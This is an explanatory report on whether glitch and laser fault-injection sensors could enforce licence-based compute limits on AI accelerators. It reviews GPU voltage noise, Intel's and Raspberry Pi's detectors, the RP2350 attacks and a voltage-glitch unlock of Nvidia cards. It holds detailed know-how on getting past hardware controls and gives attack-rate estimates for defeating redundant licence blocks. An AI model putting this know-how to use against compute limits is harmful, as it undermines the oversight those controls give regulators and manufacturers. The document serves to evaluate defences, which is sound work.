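Large changes in current across the whole chip are slow compared with its clock. Zahner and colleagues say that a GPU's current can rise by 2,000 amps or more per microsecond. At that rate, a rise from zero to 875 amps takes about 0.44 microseconds, or 660 cycles at 1.5 gigahertz. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes power surges when large groups of GPUs exchange results or save their progress. These surges build up in less than a millisecond, which may still be many thousands of cycles. An alarm based on the last eight cycles would mostly ignore changes this slow, as Ebrahimabadi and colleagues intended.

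Faster noise comes from resonance. The wires that carry power have inductance, which resists changes in current, and the capacitors along them store charge. Together they make the voltage oscillate at certain natural frequencies. If a program's power use rises and falls at one of those frequencies, the oscillations grow with each cycle.

Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, in *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops*. (A droop is a temporary drop in supply voltage.) They ran two language models with about 30 billion parameters each and measured power changes of up to 150 watts. The chip's own power meter updated only about 40 times a second, far too slowly to show the fastest changes, so they simulated those.

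The simulated power use fluctuated mostly at 10 to 30 megahertz, close to a 35-megahertz resonance in the power supply model. Most of these swings were 10 watts or less, but some reached 40 watts and lasted more than six oscillations. Matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, produced voltage drops of 45 to 120 millivolts.

These figures can't be compared directly with the sensor's 33-millivolt threshold, because they include a steady drop from the chip's average power use. In one simulation, the steady drop was 80 millivolts, and a 10-watt swing at 35 megahertz raised the total to more than 105 millivolts within four oscillations. The sensor's average would absorb the 80 millivolts but not all of the remaining 25.

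With a 1.5-gigahertz clock, one cycle of a 35-megahertz oscillation lasts about 43 clock cycles. The voltage then differs from its average over the previous eight clock cycles by up to 63% of the oscillation's amplitude. For an amplitude of 25 millivolts, the difference is about 16 millivolts, or one step on the *DELFINES* sensor, which would not set off the alarm. But if the effect grew in proportion to power, a 40-watt power swing exactly at the resonance would cause a difference of about 63 millivolts, or nearly four steps, which is as large as the change from the laser pulse in the earlier example.

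This comparison is rough, since it applies a simulated sensor made from older transistors to a simulated power supply for a different chip. The strongest swings Jiang and colleagues found were also near the resonance, not exactly on it. Even so, the comparison suggests that most of the noise from a language model would not trigger a two-step alarm, but the worst of it could set off the alarm as a laser would.

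Noise was even faster in Leng and colleagues' simulation of an older GPU, Nvidia's GTX 480, running at 700 megahertz. They found two main kinds of supply drop. Drops at around 1 megahertz affected the whole chip and reached 9.5%, while drops at around 100 megahertz affected only a small group of neighbouring cores and reached 6.4%. At 100 megahertz, one oscillation lasts seven of that GPU's clock cycles, so the voltage falls from its highest point to its lowest in three or four. A 6.4% fall over that time averages nearly 2% per cycle, about twice the step that Ebrahimabadi and colleagues considered too pessimistic.

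Jiang and colleagues also report measurements from an industry laboratory in which modern workloads caused drops of up to 28% of the normal supply voltage, more than the 20 to 23% slack on the older GPUs. If chips keep working correctly through drops this deep, a sensor may not be able to tell even a voltage glitch from ordinary activity by depth alone. However, the laboratory gave the voltages only as percentages, and a drop measured at one point may not reach every circuit. These drops are also hard to measure. Signal Integrity Journal's *The Challenge* found that the main source of error on one AI system was unwanted current in the measuring equipment's ground connections.

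### Local resistance and local noise

The 46 microohms calculated earlier apply to the whole supply, where many wires share the current. A laser draws its current through the few thin wires near its target, which have far higher resistance. A 1-milliamp pulse would lower the voltage by 46 billionths of a volt across 46 microohms, but by 10 millivolts across 10 ohms. At 80 °C, 10 millivolts is less than one step on the *DELFINES* sensor, so the sensor would miss a pulse of that strength even near the laser's target.

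The local resistance of an AI accelerator is therefore one of the most important numbers for this kind of sensor. The estimate of at least about 10 ohms may not hold for an accelerator, because its power grid is unusually dense. A manufacturer could calculate the resistance around each licence-checking circuit from the chip's layout, then confirm it with a laser test.

The sensor must also deal with noise from nearby logic. Zahner and colleagues say that current densities are passing 1 amp per square millimetre and may reach 3 or more by 2028. In an earlier simulation by Viera and colleagues, a laser-induced drop spread over roughly 60 by 10 micrometres. Logic in an area that size would draw an average of 0.6 milliamps at 1 amp per square millimetre and 1.8 milliamps at 3. The simulated laser in the 2022 pilot drew 1 milliamp, so a small patch of logic that suddenly becomes busy might change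 the local current by about as much as the laser does.

Zahner and colleagues discuss moving the voltage regulators directly underneath the processor, which could reduce the resistance of the path through the circuit board to 5 to 7 microohms. This wouldn't change the thin wires on the chip, so it shouldn't make the laser's trace much fainter. But in their simulations, the move mainly reduced slow voltage swings, which the eight-cycle average already removes. Faster swings depended more on nearby capacitors and the layout of the power connections.

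Keeping the area around the licence-checking circuit quiet might be more useful. Licence checks are rare, so the chip could pause nearby arithmetic units, wait for the voltage to settle and check the licence with the alarm set to a higher sensitivity. This would briefly interrupt much of the chip's work if it had 1,000 or more security blocks spread across it, but a single guarantee processor would need only one quiet area.

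Software could also reduce the noise. Jiang and colleagues delayed the start of each group of threads by ten clock cycles so that the groups did not all increase their power use at once. This reduced voltage drops by up to about 20% in ordinary matrix multiplications, and from roughly 100 to 60 millivolts when the GPU did several multiplications together. The programs took only about 0.7% longer to run. But a compute limit shouldn't depend on this software, because the accelerator's owner chooses which programs to run.

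### Checking again after an alarm

Ebrahimabadi and colleagues propose a simple way to recognise false alarms. When the alarm goes off, the chip withholds the result, waits eight clock cycles and repeats the calculation. If the alarm goes off again, the chip treats it as an attack. The wait lets new readings replace the old ones in the sensor's average.

This works well if the noise is random. If a 1% supply step happens during both calculations and the two alarms are independent, the chance of two false alarms is 3.03% of 3.03%, or about 0.09%. The real chance would be lower because most calculations would experience no such step.

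But the noise on an AI accelerator repeats. Jiang and colleagues found an oscillation at about 29 megahertz in one language model. At a clock speed of 1.5 gigahertz, each full swing lasts 51 clock cycles, and six last more than 300. Waiting only eight cycles after an alarm would therefore leave the chip in the middle of the same disturbance. Any calculation longer than 51 cycles would then include at least one full swing, and a swing strong enough to cause the first alarm would probably cause the second.

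Longer pauses do not necessarily solve the problem. In a program that Leng and colleagues simulated, new batches of work caused power surges about every 1,500 cycles. All the cores run the same code, so they tend to stop and restart together, and the pattern repeats for as long as the program runs. After a fixed pause, the second calculation could start at the same point in the pattern as the first.

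The chip could instead wait a random length of time, or stop the surrounding work, before it tries again. A licence may last days, so a delay of a few milliseconds would hardly matter. Jiang and colleagues found that operations with voltage drops above 100 millivolts occurred only twice in each run of a model, which suggests most randomly chosen moments would be quieter.

Repeating the calculation weakens security. If the chip treats an isolated alarm as noise, an attacker can stop after the first alarm and try again later without penalty. The chip would still withhold the result whenever the sensor detected a pulse, but the attacker would have unlimited chances to find one the sensor missed. A counter could limit how many isolated alarms the chip tolerates, but ordinary noise would also count toward that limit.

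### Combining several sensors

A chip could compare readings from several sensors before signaling an attack. If each of three sensors had a 1 in 10 million chance of a false alarm in a given cycle, and their errors were independent, the chance of all three raising a false alarm in the same cycle would be 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. A chip with up to about 21,000 such groups would then meet the target of one false alarm a year for the whole chip.

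Requiring neighbouring sensors to agree before raising an alarm would do little to prevent false alarms, because the sensors share a power grid and one supply drop can affect them all. It could also cause the chip to miss a laser pulse that affected only one sensor. For lasers, a difference between sensors may be a better warning. The supply drops that Leng and colleagues found affected at least a small group of GPU cores, while a laser's effect may extend only tens of micrometres. Two sensors a few hundred micrometres apart could therefore both register an ordinary drop but give different readings during a laser pulse.

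Local activity and temperature would both complicate this comparison. Cetin and colleagues placed 79 time-to-digital converters across an FPGA and varied its temperature between 0 and 80 °C. As the chip warmed, some sensors gave faster readings and others slower ones. The chip would have to compare changes in each sensor's reading, because a difference between two sensors could come from their locations.

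Machine learning is one way to combine such information. In its 2018 presentation, the security company Secure-IC described Smart Monitor, a product that uses a learned model to combine readings from several sensors and tolerate noise and differences between chips. The patent *Quantitative digital sensor* describes a classifier that uses readings from a group of sensors to sort alarms into true and false. It also describes estimating how much the chip has aged, which could help with the changes in sensitivity that Cetin and colleagues observed.

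In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data*, Gambra, Chatterjee and colleagues used a small neural network to sort a microcontroller's clock signals into normal operation, glitches that may cause an error, and glitches that make the chip reset. A chip could then respond differently to each. But a microcontroller does not produce the large power swings of an AI accelerator, and a network trained on voltage glitches may not detect a laser attack.

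A classifier would need extremely low error rates. With the three-step threshold in the earlier table, 1,000 sensors would raise about 3,000 false alarms a second. If a classifier correctly dismissed 99.9% of them, about three would still get through every second. To let through only one a year, it could misclassify only about one false alarm in 10<sup>11</sup>. It would also miss any real attack that it dismissed as noise.

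A classifier could do better if it also received data on the accelerator's activity. Leng and colleagues traced 99% of the large supply drops in their simulations to a few causes, such as cores restarting together after waiting for data. To prevent some of these drops, they also trained a model to predict them from the chip's activity. A security sensor could use similar predictions to ignore expected drops and flag the rest for investigation. But the remaining 1% would be far too many to treat as attacks, and the sensor could miss a laser pulse that coincided with an expected drop.

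New AI models and software would also create patterns that were not in the classifier's training data. *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)* recommends testing an attack sensor over the whole reasonable range of attacks, or against the worst-case attack by someone who knows how the defence works. For an accelerator, the manufacturer would also need to test the sensor equally broadly on ordinary programs, including ones written to produce as much noise as possible. Jiang and colleagues wrote such programs, which caused simulated voltage drops of 100 to 250 millivolts, about twice as large as those from real language models.

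## How have chips with built-in attack detectors fared under testing?

Two commercial products with built-in attack detectors have public test records. Intel built a detector called the tunable replica circuit into its 12th-generation Core processors for personal computers, and an outside laboratory failed to get an attack past it. Raspberry Pi put four glitch detectors into the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small, cheap computer on one chip), and four entries won the prize it offered for extracting a secret from the chip. Intel's record looks much better, but its tests left out lasers, and Intel didn't invite the public to attack the chips.

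### How Intel calibrated its detector

Intel originally designed the circuit to deal with ageing transistors, according to *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection*, a 2022 conference talk by Intel engineers Nemiroff and Tokunaga. Like the delay sensors described earlier, it sends a signal down a delay line and checks when the signal comes out. Intel chose it over separate voltage, clock and temperature sensors because the company had used it before, it takes up little space, and a digital circuit is easy to move to a new manufacturing process. Black Hat's notice of the talk, *Fault-Injection Detection Circuits* (2022), describes the circuit as Intel's first active detection of fault injection in high-volume products.

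The circuit protects the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small low-power processor that runs the computer's most trusted software. It monitors the power and clock entering the engine. An alarm resets the engine but leaves the rest of the chip running.

Transistors vary from chip to chip, so a delay line that suits one chip would be too sensitive or not sensitive enough on another. For each product, Intel works out the voltage at which the protected circuits start to fail at their normal clock speed, and calls it vGlitch. In the factory, test machines find the delay setting that matches each chip's speed at its normal voltage. They then subtract a constant:

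$$d_{alarm} = d_{normal} - c$$

Here $d_{normal}$ is the setting measured on that chip, and $c$ is the same for every chip of the product. Intel calculates $c$ from vGlitch and how strongly delay depends on voltage. The machine permanently stores the result, $d_{alarm}$, in the chip's fuses. A chip with faster transistors gets a longer delay line, so all chips raise the alarm at about the same voltage. The threshold is therefore close to the point of failure.

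Intel's engineers tested the chips with voltage glitches of many depths and lengths. The dangerous glitches are deep enough to cause an error but too shallow to crash the chip, since an attacker gains nothing from a crash. In the first attempt, with the delay setting at 84, the chip crashed at some glitch lengths before the detector raised an alarm. Raising the setting to 92 let the detector catch a wider range of glitches, but at 96 it had no meaningful ability to detect them.

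Nemiroff and Tokunaga concluded that they had set vGlitch too low. They changed it, calibrated new chips and repeated the tests. This time the detector caught attacks at every glitch length and raised no false alarms. Intel adopted the new calibration for all its 12th-generation Core chips.

That is a good result, but weaker than it sounds. The detector caught attacks at every glitch length, but it may have missed some glitches, and the talk's slides don't give a rate of missed alarms. They also don't give the number of chips or the hours of testing behind the absence of false alarms. If the tests had run for a total of 1,000 hours, for example, seeing no false alarms would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 26 a year per chip (at 95% confidence).

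### Riscure's attempt, and what it left out

Intel then hired Riscure, a company that tests hardware security, to attack several finished chips with voltage glitches, clock glitches and electromagnetic pulses. Riscure caused faults but reported that the chip's countermeasures detected all of them, and it never completed an attack on the security engine. Riscure's report refers to the countermeasures as a whole, so the delay circuit may not have detected every fault itself.

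The tests did not cover lasers or invasive attacks. Nemiroff and Tokunaga gave the usual reason for excluding lasers, that the attacker has to open the package, but they also mentioned research showing that some attacks work from the side with the lid still on.

The circuit also can't detect an attack that raises the supply voltage and the clock frequency together, because their effects on the delay line can cancel out. The higher voltage also speeds up the protected logic, so the attack should be dangerous mainly where some part of the engine responds to voltage differently from the delay line. Separate voltage and clock sensors would detect the two changes individually.

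An attacker may also be able to avoid the detector by attacking a different chip. Intel added the detector partly because the security engine can serve as a TPM, a component that stores keys and limits how often someone can guess a PIN. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* (2026) describes how researchers at the Technical University of Berlin defeated this limit on an Intel-based laptop. The processor had no secure storage of its own for the count of failed guesses, so it relied on a separate memory chip on the motherboard. The researchers reset the count by glitching that chip's voltage. This cut the maximum time needed to guess a six-digit PIN from about 19 years to 20 days.

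TechRadar does not mention the tunable replica circuit, so this was not a test of it. But a detector that monitors the security engine's own power and clock would probably not register a glitch on a different chip.

### The RP2350's four detectors

Raspberry Pi released the RP2350 chip in August 2024. It costs about a dollar and has two 150-megahertz processor cores. It checks at startup that its software has a valid signature. It stores keys and security settings in antifuses, the one-way memory bits used in one of Petrie's licensing designs. A coprocessor adds random delays and extra checks to the most sensitive code.

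Each of the chip's glitch detectors contains two one-bit storage circuits that should always match. If a glitch flips only one, the detector registers the mismatch. If it flips both, a delay in one of the circuits makes them differ in the next clock cycle. The product's designer can choose from four sensitivity settings and can have the chip reset itself at every alarm.

Two security firms tested the RP2350's secure startup process and attack detectors for months before the chip's release, according to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures Part 1* (2025). The paper, whose author has evaluated chips for more than ten years, calls the RP2350 possibly one of the most secure general-purpose microcontrollers on the market. Careless design therefore doesn't explain the attacks described below.

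Raspberry Pi hid a 128-bit secret in the antifuse memory and offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract it. Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of 2024, as it announced in *30000 badges and still no hack*. It had received four valid entries by the new deadline and paid the full $20,000 for each.

### Detection at each sensitivity setting

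IOActive, a security company that was among the winners, also measured how well the detectors caught voltage glitches. It glitched the core's power supply while a program counted through a simple loop. A glitch succeeded if the count was wrong and no detector had triggered.

| Sensitivity setting | Highest share of attempts that succeeded undetected | Behaviour of the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | Almost 14% | Never triggered |
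| 1 | Similar to setting 0 | Never triggered |
| 2 | Nearly 7% | Many faults triggered only one, two or three |
| 3 (highest) | About 0.00016% | Faults almost always triggered all four |

Two of the four settings offered no protection, and an attacker would have defeated the third within seconds. The highest setting was tens of thousands of times better, but IOActive still needed just under six hours on average to defeat it, making about 30 attempts a second and succeeding once in every 625,000.

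The percentages are an attacker's odds per attempt, not the share of faults that the detectors missed, which a designer would want to know. If glitches caused faults as often at the highest setting as at the lowest, the results would suggest that the detectors missed roughly one fault in 90,000 (14% divided by 0.00016%). The real figure could be very different because IOActive used different ranges of glitches at different settings. If a smaller proportion of glitches caused faults at the highest setting, the detectors missed a larger share of those faults.

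IOActive's conditions favoured the attacker. The team had removed components that smooth the supply voltage, had a precise signal for timing each glitch, and was attacking a program that repeated the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles. IOActive thinks the same method might take several months against a real product with further protection in its software. But according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, Hextree, the security company that helped to run the challenge, found that even at the detectors' highest setting, enough glitches went undetected to make attacks feasible with some effort.

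### Five attacks

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper by the researchers behind the attacks, describes all five. Four were the winning contest entries, and Hextree found the fifth outside the contest. The costs in the table come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), and the fixes are those in A4, a revised version of the chip.

| Attack | Did the detectors stop it? | Cost, where known | Fix |
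|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch on the antifuse memory's supply (Cullen) | No, they do not monitor that supply | Well under $1,000 | Changes to the circuitry around the memory |
| Voltage glitch during a restart (Muench) | No, their calibration suited a faster clock | Relatively cheap equipment | New startup code |
| Laser pulse during the signature check (Courdesses) | No | Under €1,000 for a home-built laser system | New startup code |
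| Two faults from electromagnetic pulses (Hextree) | No, the faults were too localised | No figure | New startup code |
| Reading the antifuses with an ion beam (IOActive) | Not relevant, since it causes no glitch | $400 to $600 an hour for several days per chip | None, only advice on how to store secrets |

The two voltage attacks are the most awkward results for the detectors, which are meant to catch voltage glitches. Cullen disturbed a supply pin that feeds the antifuse memory. The memory's separate safeguard against power failures failed too, and the chip started with its debugging port open despite settings that should have closed it. Muench glitched the voltage while the chip was running startup code, which let him run unsigned software. Muench and colleagues found by experiment that the detectors were suited to a 150 megahertz clock, and the chip was using a slower one at the time.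 The detectors' circuit design could have been sound in both cases, but they didn't properly cover the supply Cullen disturbed or the operating mode Muench attacked.

Courdesses's attack is closer to what someone would attempt against a licence check. A single laser-induced fault made the chip check the signature on one piece of software and then run another. The electromagnetic attack needed two faults, and Hextree could produce the pair fairly reliably, which gave access to a locked part of the memory. Raspberry Pi says that such localised faults do not disturb the detectors. Muench and colleagues are a little more cautious, saying that each detector only measures conditions at its own location and may miss a fault elsewhere.

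IOActive's ion-beam attack revealed whether at least one bit in each neighbouring pair was a 1, but not which one. IOActive expects to be able to improve on this and believes that the technique applies broadly to antifuse memories (IOActive, 2025). It sees little additional risk for products that store a different secret in every chip, but if products share one secret, several days of work on a single chip would compromise all of them.

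Some of these attacks leave more evidence than others. According to the *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025), Cullen's and Courdesses's methods required irreversible changes to the chip itself, while Muench's glitch and Hextree's pulses did not. Keysight warns that someone could package the voltage attacks as a "modchip", a small add-on circuit that typically sells for less than $100. Muench's attack took months to find, with many dead ends, but a modchip buyer would not have to repeat that work.

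### How Raspberry Pi changed its mind

After the contest, Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how effective its glitch detectors were, how hard it is to cause several faults reliably when the timing is uncertain, and how costly and complex laser attacks are.

Laser prices had been falling. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* put commercial laser stations at up to $150,000 and reported a plan for an open-source one that would cost about $500. Courdesses built a system from scratch for a price between the two, much closer to $500, and it worked despite the compromises his budget required.

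The A4 revision came out in July 2025, almost a year after the original chip. In *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, Raspberry Pi says the revision fixes four of the five weaknesses and adds defences to the startup code. The fixes it lists are to that code and to the circuitry around the antifuse memory, not to the glitch detectors. This is probably sensible, since a check that still gives the right answer after one fault doesn't need a detector to catch that fault.

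But a revision helps only people who buy new chips. Raspberry Pi had already sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350, and it can't update the startup code on those chips. Owners of the original version can prevent Muench's and Hextree's attacks by permanently switching off certain functions. Raspberry Pi's only remedy for Cullen's and Courdesses's attacks was a new chip.

### The second challenge and a new laser attack

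Raspberry Pi launched a second $20,000 challenge alongside the A4. This one tests whether an attacker can work out an encryption key by measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. In November 2025, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) reported that the encryption software was still unbeaten, and the company moved the deadline to the end of the year. After almost six months without a winner, it made the task easier by removing the randomness that hides the pattern of calculations, and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). No winning entry appears to have become public since.

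This is encouraging for the encryption software, but it isn't evidence about the glitch detectors, because an attacker who only takes measurements doesn't disturb the chip. An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence by itself, since the first challenge had no winner after a month but had four by the end of the year.

Meanwhile, another laser attack defeated the corrected chip. *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, the November 2026 paper cited earlier, reports an experiment at the security company Ledger on one A4 chip. The chip held the same kind of protected secret as in the first challenge, and its glitch detectors were set to maximum sensitivity. The attack used laser pulses to reopen the disabled debugging port and extracted the full 128-bit secret.

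The paper doesn't report whether any detector triggered, but if one did, it didn't protect the secret. The weakness was that the chip's designers duplicated the setting that disables debugging but not a register that can override it. The setting exists in eight copies, so a single wrong bit can't change it, but the register has no such protection.

The equipment cost about $250,000, compared with €1,000 for Courdesses's, and each chip needs destructive preparation before the laser can reach the silicon. Once the researcher had calibrated the equipment, however, reopening the port took as little as five seconds. The hardest part was learning where to aim. The researcher tested only one chip, so it isn't clear how much of that work would carry over to another.

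Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026), a report on the same attack, says the glitch detectors blocked ordinary glitching and so forced the attackers to use a laser. That overstates the detectors' effect, given Muench's attack and IOActive's six hours. But at the highest setting they do make voltage glitches much harder, which plausibly pushes skilled attackers towards lasers.

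Attackers have also chosen lasers for other protected chips. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes going straight to a laser because the target was a certified secure chip with active countermeasures. In 2020, Hériveaux's *Black Box Laser Fault Injection On A Secure Memory* described a laser attack on a memory chip that had voltage-glitch sensors and a metal shield on top but no defence against light. More recently, the chip maker Tropic Square disclosed that a laser fault could bypass the firmware signature check in every production version of its TROPIC01 security chip.

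### Why Intel's record looks better

The difference is partly due to engineering. Intel placed its detector where power and clock enter one small subsystem, calibrated it for each chip, and revised the calibration when tests showed gaps. The RP2350's detectors had to cover a whole microcontroller with several power supplies and more than one clock speed, and two of the five attacks exploited this. If Raspberry Pi had run tests like Intel's in every operating mode, it might have found the slow-clock problem before Muench did.

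The scope of the tests explains more of the difference. Intel excluded the classes of attack that include the laser and ion-beam attacks on the RP2350, so its clean record isn't evidence of resistance to them. Both designs were tested against voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses, and Intel's did better. Its success against electromagnetic pulses is more interesting because such pulses got past the RP2350's detectors by affecting only a small area. A subsystem small enough for one pulse to affect most of it would be easier to protect with detectors, but Nemiroff and Tokunaga don't report how large the affected areas were.

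The results also depend on how much effort the attackers made. Intel's slides do not include how long Riscure, a specialist laboratory, worked or how much it knew about the chip. The RP2350 had already been through months of professional testing when the contest began, and outsiders still found new ways in. Raspberry Pi had helped them by publishing the startup code, which Keysight calls a rare move in a secretive industry, and the chips cost a dollar each, so people could destroy as many as they liked. The contest also rewarded any route to the secret, while Intel's tests covered only whether an attacker could get a glitch past its countermeasures.

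The RP2350's list of failures may be longer because the chip has been studied more thoroughly, so it doesn't show that the design is weaker. Raspberry Pi's record is the more useful of the two for a buyer judging a chip, because it includes the conditions under which the defences failed.

### The distance to an AI accelerator

Neither product resembles a data-centre accelerator. The experiment in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* exposed about 1.37 square millimetres of logic on the RP2350, while an accelerator measures several hundred square millimetres. Covering 500 square millimetres at the RP2350's density of detectors would take about 1,500 of them, and that density was too low to catch localised faults on the RP2350.

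The electrical conditions in these tests differ even more from those in an AI accelerator. Intel's security engine is a low-power processor, and IOActive's test program only counted. Neither test exposed a detector to hundreds of amps rising and falling with the work of a language model. Intel's lack of false alarms therefore can't predict how often the same circuit would trigger beside a GPU's arithmetic units. IOActive measured only how often attacks succeeded, not how often the detectors gave false alarms. In 2022 Nemiroff said that Intel's server chips might get the circuit later, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Adds New Circuit to Chips to Ward Off Motherboard Exploits*. A published test on those chips would come closer to the conditions in an accelerator.

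Both products also reset when an alarm goes off, so an attacker can keep trying for hours, as IOActive did. Neither record includes a test of a chip that permanently disables itself, so neither provides evidence of how many healthy chips that response would destroy.

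## Would these sensors protect a compute limit on an AI accelerator?

The people who broke the RP2350 each had to succeed only once, on one chip, whereas a company that wants to escape a compute limit has to keep it disabled on thousands of chips for as long as it uses them. Detectors that delayed IOActive by six hours could be far more useful against such a company, because the delay would apply to every chip and perhaps to every licence period.

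The case for relying on sensors is strongest for Petrie's embedded off-switch. Its main design stores no secret, so a successful fault attack reveals no key that would unlock other chips. Petrie assumes two licences a day, so an attacker who gets one security block to accept a bad licence gains about half a day's use of that block, and the chip may have 10,000 blocks. Petrie argues that having thousands of blocks reverses the usual rule in computer security, that a defender must stop every attack while an attacker needs only one success.

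### What 10,000 blocks are worth

Suppose that an attempt to defeat a block succeeds one time in 100. If the blocks fail independently and the attacker has to defeat all 10,000 in the same attempt, the chance of success is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

which is as good as zero. But the attacker doesn't have to defeat them all in the same attempt. A block that accepts a bad licence adds to its allowance and keeps it while the attacker moves on to the next block. Each block then takes 100 attempts on average, and the whole chip takes a million. At the 30 attempts a second that IOActive made on the RP2350, a million attempts would take about nine hours.

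A voltage glitch could be faster still, because the blocks share a power supply and one glitch can reach all of them at once. If the blocks still fail independently of each other, the expected number still locked after $n$ glitches is $10{,}000 \times 0.99^n$, which falls below one after about 920. Petrie suggests having blocks check their licences at random times, so that a glitch would catch few of them during a check. If only one block in 1,000 was checking at any moment, the attacker would need about 920,000 glitches.

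The attacker's odds also improve with practice. *GlitchLab* (2026), which presents an automated search for effective voltage glitches, describes a physical attacker as looking for a first fault and then for settings that reproduce it reliably. Identical blocks would probably fail under similar settings. If the first block took 100 attempts and each of the others took two, the total would be about 20,000 attempts.

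The attacker also may not need to unlock every block. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, Nvidia sells its A100 with only 108 of the chip's 128 groups of cores switched on so that it can use chips with some defective cores. Accelerators can therefore work with part of their silicon disabled, and someone who unlocked the blocks in a quarter of the cores might get a quarter of the accelerator's performance. To prevent this, designers would have to put blocks on the paths that all the cores share, such as the routes to memory, as well as in the cores.

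### Making the gains disappear

The number of blocks matters less than how long each success lasts. Because licences expire, the attacker has to keep defeating the same blocks. Attacking one block at a time, they would need

$$r \geq \frac{N}{pT}$$

attempts per second, where $N$ is the number of blocks, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $T$ the length of a licence in seconds. With 10,000 blocks, a 1% chance and half-day licences, that is 23 attempts a second on each chip, or 230,000 a second to keep 10,000 chips running. One-hour licences would raise it to about 280 a second per chip. They would also leave honest customers with little time to deal with a network failure, which is why Petrie suggests that licences could last for days.

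A sensor helps by lowering $p$. If each success took six hours, as it did for IOActive, only about two of a chip's 10,000 blocks would be unlocked at any one time.

These figures apply only if an allowance runs down with time. In Petrie's design, however, it falls by one per operation, so an idle block keeps its allowance. An attacker could leave the chip idle until every block was unlocked and then run it for half a day. Counting clock cycles instead, as Petrie's firmware scheme does, would prevent this. Designers could also cap the allowance at one or two licences to prevent anyone from building up a reserve.

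Switching off the power sets every allowance to zero, so an attacker whose glitch crashes the chip badly enough to force a restart loses everything gained so far. An alarm could have the same effect on purpose. If one alarm cleared every block on the chip, the attacker would need 10,000 successes with no alarm in between. The chance of that is

$$\left(\frac{s}{s+d}\right)^{N}$$

where $s$ is the chance that an attempt unlocks a block and $d$ the chance that it sets off an alarm. Suppose $s$ is 1% and the sensor is so poor that it reacts to only one attempt in 10,000. The result is still about 6 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. Redundancy and sensors are therefore much stronger together than either is alone.

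In Petrie's milder version, each block would have its own glitch detector, which would reset that block's allowance. This should work well against a glitch that reaches the whole chip, since many detectors would react and each would clear its own block. It would do little against a laser aimed at one block, because a block that is still locked has no allowance to lose. Clearing the whole chip would be more effective and would disrupt an honest user's work little more, since even one locked block can make the chip's results wrong.

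A chip-wide response needs some connection between the blocks, which an attacker could try to cut. O'Gara and colleagues suggest having separate protections check and trigger one another, so that an attacker can't study and remove them one at a time.

### Identical blocks have identical blind spots

The figure of 6 × 10<sup>−44</sup> also assumes that the sensor reacts at random. A real sensor may detect a pulse every time under some conditions and never under others, as in the *DELFINES* simulations. An attacker who found such a blind spot would trigger no alarms and would again need a million attempts, or far fewer with practice.

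Every block with the same sensor would have the same blind spot. On the RP2350, for example, the slower clock was a blind spot for all four detectors.

Anything else that the blocks have in common can undermine the redundancy too. If $c$ is the chance that an attempt exploits a shared weakness and defeats every block at once, the chance of success becomes

$$P = c + (1-c)\,p^{N} \approx c$$

With $c$ at one in a million, the attacker's odds are one in a million whether the chip has 100 blocks or 10,000.

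The supply voltage and the clock are the obvious shared weaknesses. Disturbing either might also make many random number generators less random at once, which is one reason to combine several sources of randomness in each block, as Petrie proposes. In the variants that record used licences in antifuses, several blocks would probably share the circuit that supplies the high voltage for writing. A factory test mode that switched the blocks off would be worse than any of these. The override register in the corrected RP2350 was a similar weakness.

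Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block and laying out the same kind in several ways. This works only if every important path passes through more than one kind. Using several types of sensor would help for the same reason, but a manufacturer would have to calibrate and test each type.

Nobody can yet say how small $c$ would be. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum et al.) found no standard way to test the security of these chips. It describes existing defences as fixes for particular known attacks, and says a new method of attack can easily get around them.

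### The owner sets the conditions

An accelerator's owner can run it at the voltage and temperature where its sensors work worst. The chip could refuse to check licences outside the range in which the manufacturer tested the sensors, but that range would have to include the heat and low voltage of normal use.

The owner can also practise on spare chips, and nobody outside the building would know unless the chips had to report their alarms. The attacker in *GlitchLab* needs only physical access to the board and its power supply, not source code or an earlier map of the chip's weak points.

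When the chip has no power, its sensors detect nothing. An attacker can then open the package, edit a circuit or replace a component, and when the power returns, the sensors may measure a normal supply voltage and clock. Injecting a fault is no easier with the power off, because no licence check is running and all the allowances are zero. O'Gara and colleagues suggest backup batteries or capacitors, and even keeping the hardware powered during shipping, as companies keep some goods refrigerated. Even with continuous power, the sensors detect only changes in what they monitor, so detecting an intrusion also requires a sensor on the package or an enclosure around it.

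### A lock that an owner has already removed

In 2026, a researcher known as Kate removed factory limits from Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a 2021 card for mining cryptocurrency. The card contains the same silicon as the A100, but Nvidia had disabled most of its memory and many of its cores. Kate disturbed the supply voltage to permanently change settings that were supposed to be fixed. TechRadar reports that a card sold with 8 gigabytes of memory could then use up to 80 gigabytes. In one arithmetic benchmark, an unlocked card was about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100. However, its fast links to other cards did not fully work, and nobody had tested its performance on the specialised matrix units that AI models use.

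Each card took between one and 48 hours to unlock and needed changes to the board and individual tuning. At that rate, 100 workbenches could unlock 10,000 cards in between four and 200 days. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres, so manual work on this scale has a precedent. The skill required may also be falling, since Kate had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra design the circuit board for the attack.

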